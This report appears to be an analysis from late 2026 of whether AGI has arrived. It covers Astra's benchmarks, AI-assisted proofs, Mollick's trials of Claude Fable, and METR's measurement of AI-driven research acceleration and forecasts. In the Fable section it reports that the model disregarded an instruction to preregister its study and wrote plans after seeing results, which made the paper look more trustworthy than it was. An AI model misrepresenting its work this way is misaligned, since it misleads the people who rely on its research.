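The society also objects to crediting Astra with what other systems can do. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A more capable, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. OpenAI could answer that a harness might combine the two models, and Burnell and colleagues would presumably count the combination as one system. But somebody would have to build it and test it as a whole, because a combination can fail in ways its parts don't, for instance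 by sending a task to the wrong model.

Astra's results on realistic computer work are more modest than its results on games. OpenAI reported these scores:

| Test | Type of work | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating an ordinary computer | 72.6%, with partial credit |
| Agents' Last Exam | Office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks through a command line | 57.9% |
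| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with several steps | 41.4% |

All four figures are OpenAI's own, whereas ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 independently. OpenAI ran its tests in research settings or through its API, and warns that ChatGPT may behave differently.

Astra's 72.6% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra finished. An agent that filled in most of every expense claim but never submitted one could still collect many points. People scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld, but version 2.0 is a different test, so the similar scores don't show that Astra has caught up with people. The comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative. Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

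Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench is weak evidence that it meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The score doesn't prove that Astra falls short, though, since people might do badly on the same tasks.

### Ten tasks and a bar of eight

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports, and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He pointed instead to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The bet runs until the end of 2027. The verdicts below are judgments based on evidence from 2026 and do not decide the bet.

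| Task, in brief | Verdict | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Untested | A fair trial needs a film too recent for the training data |
| Do the same for a new novel | Untested | Claude Fable 5.2 analysed 1,186 stories, which isn't the same as understanding a new novel |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Probably met | Fable built a much longer literature course, and checks found no major errors |
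| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Untested | Astra learned small grid games faster than people, but most video games are far more complicated |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Untested | A legal AI company praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement, but praise isn't a count of invented cases |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unmet | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is far from reliable |
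| Write books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize, almost unaided | Unmet | Fable's writing still needs a person to correct its taste |
| Write screenplays that deserve an Oscar, almost unaided | Unmet | Fable's short video with a twist ending is the nearest thing, and it is a long way off |
| Make discoveries that deserve a Nobel Prize, almost unaided | Unmet | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be important enough, but a mathematician steered the work |
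| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Probably met | Claude and Astra have both formalised mathematics at research level |

The ninth task is the hardest to judge. OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes proof to AI agents, so that result could become a better candidate than the Riemann hypothesis if it survives scrutiny and people had little part in it. Even if AI systems passed all four untested tasks, the total would be only six.

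Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. This is true of at least the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. A system must pass eight of the ten tasks, so even one that passed the other seven would have to pass one of these three, which very few people ever manage. Most people would pass perhaps four of the ten. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus also helped to develop, uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and most well-educated adults couldn't write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar.

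In Marcus's defence, he and Brundage called eight successes strong evidence of general intelligence, not a minimum requirement. Nearly everyone would fall short of eight and still be generally intelligent. The list is therefore a reasonable way to settle a bet, but failing it is poor evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

Forrester's own standard is much lower. It classes Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI, its analysts concede that the learning lasts only for a session, the collaboration is unreliable and the system needs close supervision. These concessions greatly weaken the claim of competence. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. This shift in meaning explains much of the argument over Astra.

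### The proofs

The most famous of the new results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He had developed it with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they could be.

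Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a series of transformations and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

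The proof had about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. But Alpöge had released it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts each step of a Lean proof only if it follows logically from what came before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others.

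The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof of an easier statement with the same name would pass. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and found that the two matched.

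In early December 2026 the main results stood as follows:

| Result | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September | OpenAI's unreleased model | OpenAI says Astra verified it; independent scrutiny was still under way in September, and no prize has followed |
| 722 manuscripts, October | An unreleased OpenAI model | Many include Lean proofs; OpenAI warns that the unformalised results could contain errors |
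| A stronger Navier–Stokes result, 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University | Announced, without a prize decision |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Alpöge with Claude | The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it on 21 November; the prize is undecided |

The Navier–Stokes prize problem concerns whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. The outside force in the first row matters because it is easier to cause a breakdown by pushing on the fluid than to show that one can happen by itself. But the official problem statement allows a suitably smooth force.

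The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the prize rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The lack of a prize is therefore weak evidence that a proof is wrong. An error in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis now looks very unlikely, but people don't yet understand the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has published a 265-page account of the ideas behind it, with several intermediate results still missing.

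These results are strong evidence against any claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof seemed to require new mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. If Claude supplied such an idea, that would count against Zahavy's view that language models lack the creative leap. But the crucial idea may have been Alpöge's substitute for the calculus technique, and mathematicians can't tell until they understand the proof. They are also working through a 900-page draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

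The results are much weaker evidence of general ability, because in formal mathematics a program can check every step, which is ideal for reinforcement learning. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still have trouble planning a wedding. Even physics is harder to check than mathematics. Inc. Russia reports that in November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that he had developed with Astra. Physicists are still debating it, and no equivalent of Lean can check whether a theory describes nature.

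The Riemann proof was also much longer than it needed to be. Alpöge admits that it contains many unnecessary developments. Five days after the announcement, some of his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original. The first version was released without this simplification, although Claude could help with it.

### What Fable got right and didn't notice

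Ethan Mollick, a professor who teaches entrepreneurship, found the same weakness in much more ordinary work. He tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defines AGI there as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most complete jobs. He judges that the model "almost" meets this definition and calls it Jagged AGI.

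Fable did best where it could quickly check whether something worked. Mollick asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, and he knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the keyboard's two control apps to find out how the lights, knob and joystick worked, then wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Mollick then told Fable to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before any customers could pay, partly because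 he worried that they wouldn't get their money's worth. The experiment therefore didn't test whether Fable could run the business.

For a third trial, Fable recreated a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks the work would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but so dull that he called it a brutal slog, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems with great confidence, without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but found none of them by itself.

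The last example is original research. Fable estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and that British registrations fell by about 17% when the fee rose from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable changes in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick thinks the paper is better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. It is 182 pages long because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

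A more serious fault was that Fable did not properly preregister the study, as Mollick had told it to. Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis and methods before seeing the results, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. A reader who saw only the finished plans could easily have trusted the paper more than it deserved.

By Mollick's own definition, the trials are weaker evidence for "almost" than they seem. He compares the business plan with the work of MBA students and the paper with that of doctoral students, but these students are not experts. He also chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, and no experts attempted the same work for comparison. Still, Fable produced four substantial pieces of work from short requests, whereas AutoGPT could rarely finish a simple errand. Experts can get a great deal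 out of that ability because they know what good work looks like, but a customer without the expertise might accept the first version.

### Forecasts from people who are still waiting

Some of the people best placed to declare AGI say instead that it is close. Legg has raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, which links the change to November's run of scientific results. Hassabis, whose standard is more demanding, said in October that he expected AGI in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala, though other accounts give longer figures.

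Both forecasts imply that AGI hasn't arrived, which Marcus, Goertzel and Bach also believe. Legg and Hassabis differ from LeCun, who was still arguing in November that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. They also have a commercial reason to play down a competitor's model, as Huang had a commercial reason to praise a customer's.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shouldn't directly raise anyone's estimate for minimal AGI by much. Legg's test depends on a system's weakest ordinary ability, so a system that proves famous theorems but can't learn a job would still fail. The proof matters more if it means AI systems will soon be able to do the research needed to remove such weaknesses, which is roughly why Patel moved his forecast earlier.

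## Late 2026: whether current methods can find what they lack

Patel's forecast rests on an indirect form of the sufficiency claim. It requires only that current methods produce systems good enough at AI research to find out how to build AGI, even if those methods can't produce AGI by themselves.

### What the argument needs

The argument has four premises:

1. Systems built with current methods can do a large share of AI research, or make human researchers much faster.
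2. Faster research makes models improve faster, instead of leaving researchers with more ideas than they have chips to test.
3. The missing abilities, such as continual learning, are things that this kind of research can find.
4. The research finds them before chips, power or money run short, or before new ideas become too hard to come by.

Researchers can already roughly measure the first two premises by checking how fast models improve and how much of the work AI does. They can partly forecast the fourth. The third is much harder to test before somebody succeeds, and the argument could fail there even if the first two are true. An agent can find out within hours whether a change makes training cheaper. Finding out whether a system gets better at a job over six months takes six months, unless researchers can simulate the job convincingly. AI might therefore speed up research on cheaper training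 enormously, but research on learning over months very little.

The indirect argument could also succeed even if the sufficiency claim is false. Suppose that in 2028 agents discover a way of learning that has little in common with today's methods, and it leads to AGI. Current methods would have produced AGI, but only through a fundamentally new idea. Anyone who mainly wants to know when AGI will arrive can ignore the distinction, but Sutton and LeCun could fairly say they had been right about language models.

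### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the first two premises is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data on training, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

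The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including the unreleased models made a difference, because Anthropic had reported a figure of only 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

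METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace.

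In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave far higher figures, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. For example, a hypothetical 100-day project might involve 50 days of human work and 50 days of waiting for experiments to run. If people did their work 12 times as fast, the project would still take about 54 days, making it only 1.85 times as fast. Even if an AI assistant did all the human work instantly, the project would be at most twice as fast, unless the assistant also found ways to run fewer or shorter experiments.

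This is why bottlenecks matter to the second premise. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computation would stop further progress within 12 months. But it said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information, and that it wasn't confident in its current view.

### Twice as fast at what?

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap". His concern is reasonable, but without that evidence, readers have to rely mostly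 on METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

METR's second review in November found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerated its progress before selling shares to the public that month.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different benchmark analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also points out that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

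The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, which is where reinforcement learning works best. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work looks very different. Between June and October, the length of research task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasters had extrapolated from METR's time horizons. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything as detailed, so he and METR could both be right. Anthropic's models may be getting better at well-specified tasks twice as fast as before while messier work improves more slowly. The messier work matters more for the third premise, because nobody can write a clear specification for an idea that nobody has had.

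### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

Anthropic had its own reason to measure the acceleration, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, where AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the company's changing statements, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) adds the September figure.

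| Date in 2026 | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times the earlier pace, but no sustained doubling |
| 5 November | METR's study | About 1.9 times, as of October |
| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
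| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | The company has met the threshold, judging by what it expects from future models |

METR's study supersedes the August and September assessments because it covers the same company with later data. The last two rows don't contradict each other, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns Anthropic's expected rate of progress. The policy allows expectations as evidence because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for the scores would notice the acceleration too late. But an expectation is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind this one.

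METR's measurement doesn't quite establish a doubling either, because its confidence interval starts at 1.5. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, although the private risk report's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97.

### Helping with research and doing it alone

AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by helping people. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". There were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

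*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) shows what can go wrong without that human part. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic now has better models. Still, METR's study doesn't supersede this finding, because the two are consistent. If an agent can do the engineering but can't judge whether the result is worth having, a researcher who supplies that judgment can work much faster, while an agent left alone can produce a lot of research that nobody wants.

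The indirect argument doesn't strictly require autonomy. Human researchers could find the missing abilities with AI assistance, and doubling the pace of research would bring that discovery sooner. Full automation matters because a company can run many more AI researchers than it can hire human ones. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that no AI system can yet develop the next model unaided, but that this could soon change.

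### When the loop sustains itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI research, which then produces better AI systems. This loop can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

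Suppose that a 1% better model makes research 0.5% more productive, and that 1% more productive research makes the next model 0.8% better. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4, so each improvement leads to another 0.4 times as large. An initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the total approaches about 16.7%. If the product were 1.2, the 10% would lead to a further 12%, then 14.4%, with each gain larger than the last.

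Using data available by September, Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues roughly calculated that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. METR's study, published two months later, suggests that the calculation may already be out of date. It doesn't refute the calculation, because a company can double its pace while the product is still below 1. Determining whether the loops can now sustain an acceleration would require knowing whether the pace keeps rising with each new generation of models, and a year of noisy data can hardly settle that.

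Two factors can weaken the loop. AI may become good at raising benchmark scores in AI research without getting better at other valuable work, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this effect frontier hardness and adds a third factor, the delay before a better model starts to make research more productive.

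### Power, chips and money

Faster research still requires computation. Anthropic's training compute kept growing while AI sped up the research, so METR's finding doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could probably train a model using about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, which leaves room for a 400-fold increase. The largest models since then have probably used more, so perhaps a hundredfold increase remains.

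- **Power.** Epoch expected single sites to reach between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, and thought that companies could spread a training run over several sites to go further. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest data centre in operation, at about 0.95 gigawatts.
- **Chips.** Factories can produce enough for a run of this size only if they keep expanding the capacity for packaging chips and making fast memory.
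- **Money.** Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Four more years of such growth would bring the total to about $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of the American economy.

Funding looks like the limit that could take effect soonest, since investors can stop paying long before the electricity runs out. The limits leave room for substantial scaling, but not for another increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to today's models.

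For pretraining alone, the scaling formula with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants implies that the remaining 2.6 tenfold increases in computation, or about 400 times as much, would remove about 60% of the loss that training can still reduce. They would also require about 20 times as much text, and 20 times LeCun's typical training set is more than the estimated stock of public text. Developers will probably put much of the computation into reinforcement learning and experiments instead. The indirect argument depends on that research succeeding within a few years, because later progress would depend much more on ideas and much less on extra computation.

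### Forecasts and what they forecast

The AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's study. The group uses several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI for which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best ones in the world without AI.
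- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| All six forecasters at the project | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
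| The same six | November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April and May | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, in the same survey | April and May | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the April figure, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the August and November figures. Comparing April with November would understate the change, because research takes judgment as well as coding. The August and November forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher are directly comparable. Kokotajlo was the most optimistic about speed in August, so the others moved further than he did.

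Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it was. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These extended the recent rate of improvement, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, or employees' own estimates of their productivity, which gave the latest date.

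Most of these methods depend on Anthropic's recent progress, and often on Anthropic's own data, so they don't independently confirm one another. When a model gave the measured result a very low probability, the measurement may also be too high. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as in the estimate that includes other companies' models, and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has raised the pace only to about 1.3. Filtering the simulations for 1.7 rules out that possibility in advance. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

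The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project disagree about when AI will reach a given level, not just about how to define AGI. The experts' definition of AGI is demanding, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding on most tasks, and the AI Futures Project expects it more than 20 years earlier. The full gap is larger, because the experts' dates assume that most of the panel will agree AGI has arrived by 2100, and the median expert saw a 20% chance that they won't. However, the survey took place before most of the year's strongest models were released and half a year before METR's study, and the institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 isn't directly comparable with either forecast, because minimal AGI only has to match typical people.

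The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify either delay. Both are also short compared with a forecast that covers a whole year. Amodei's proposal that Congress require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days could matter more. Anthropic's last three internal models finished training within about four months, so that wait would often be longer than the gap between models.
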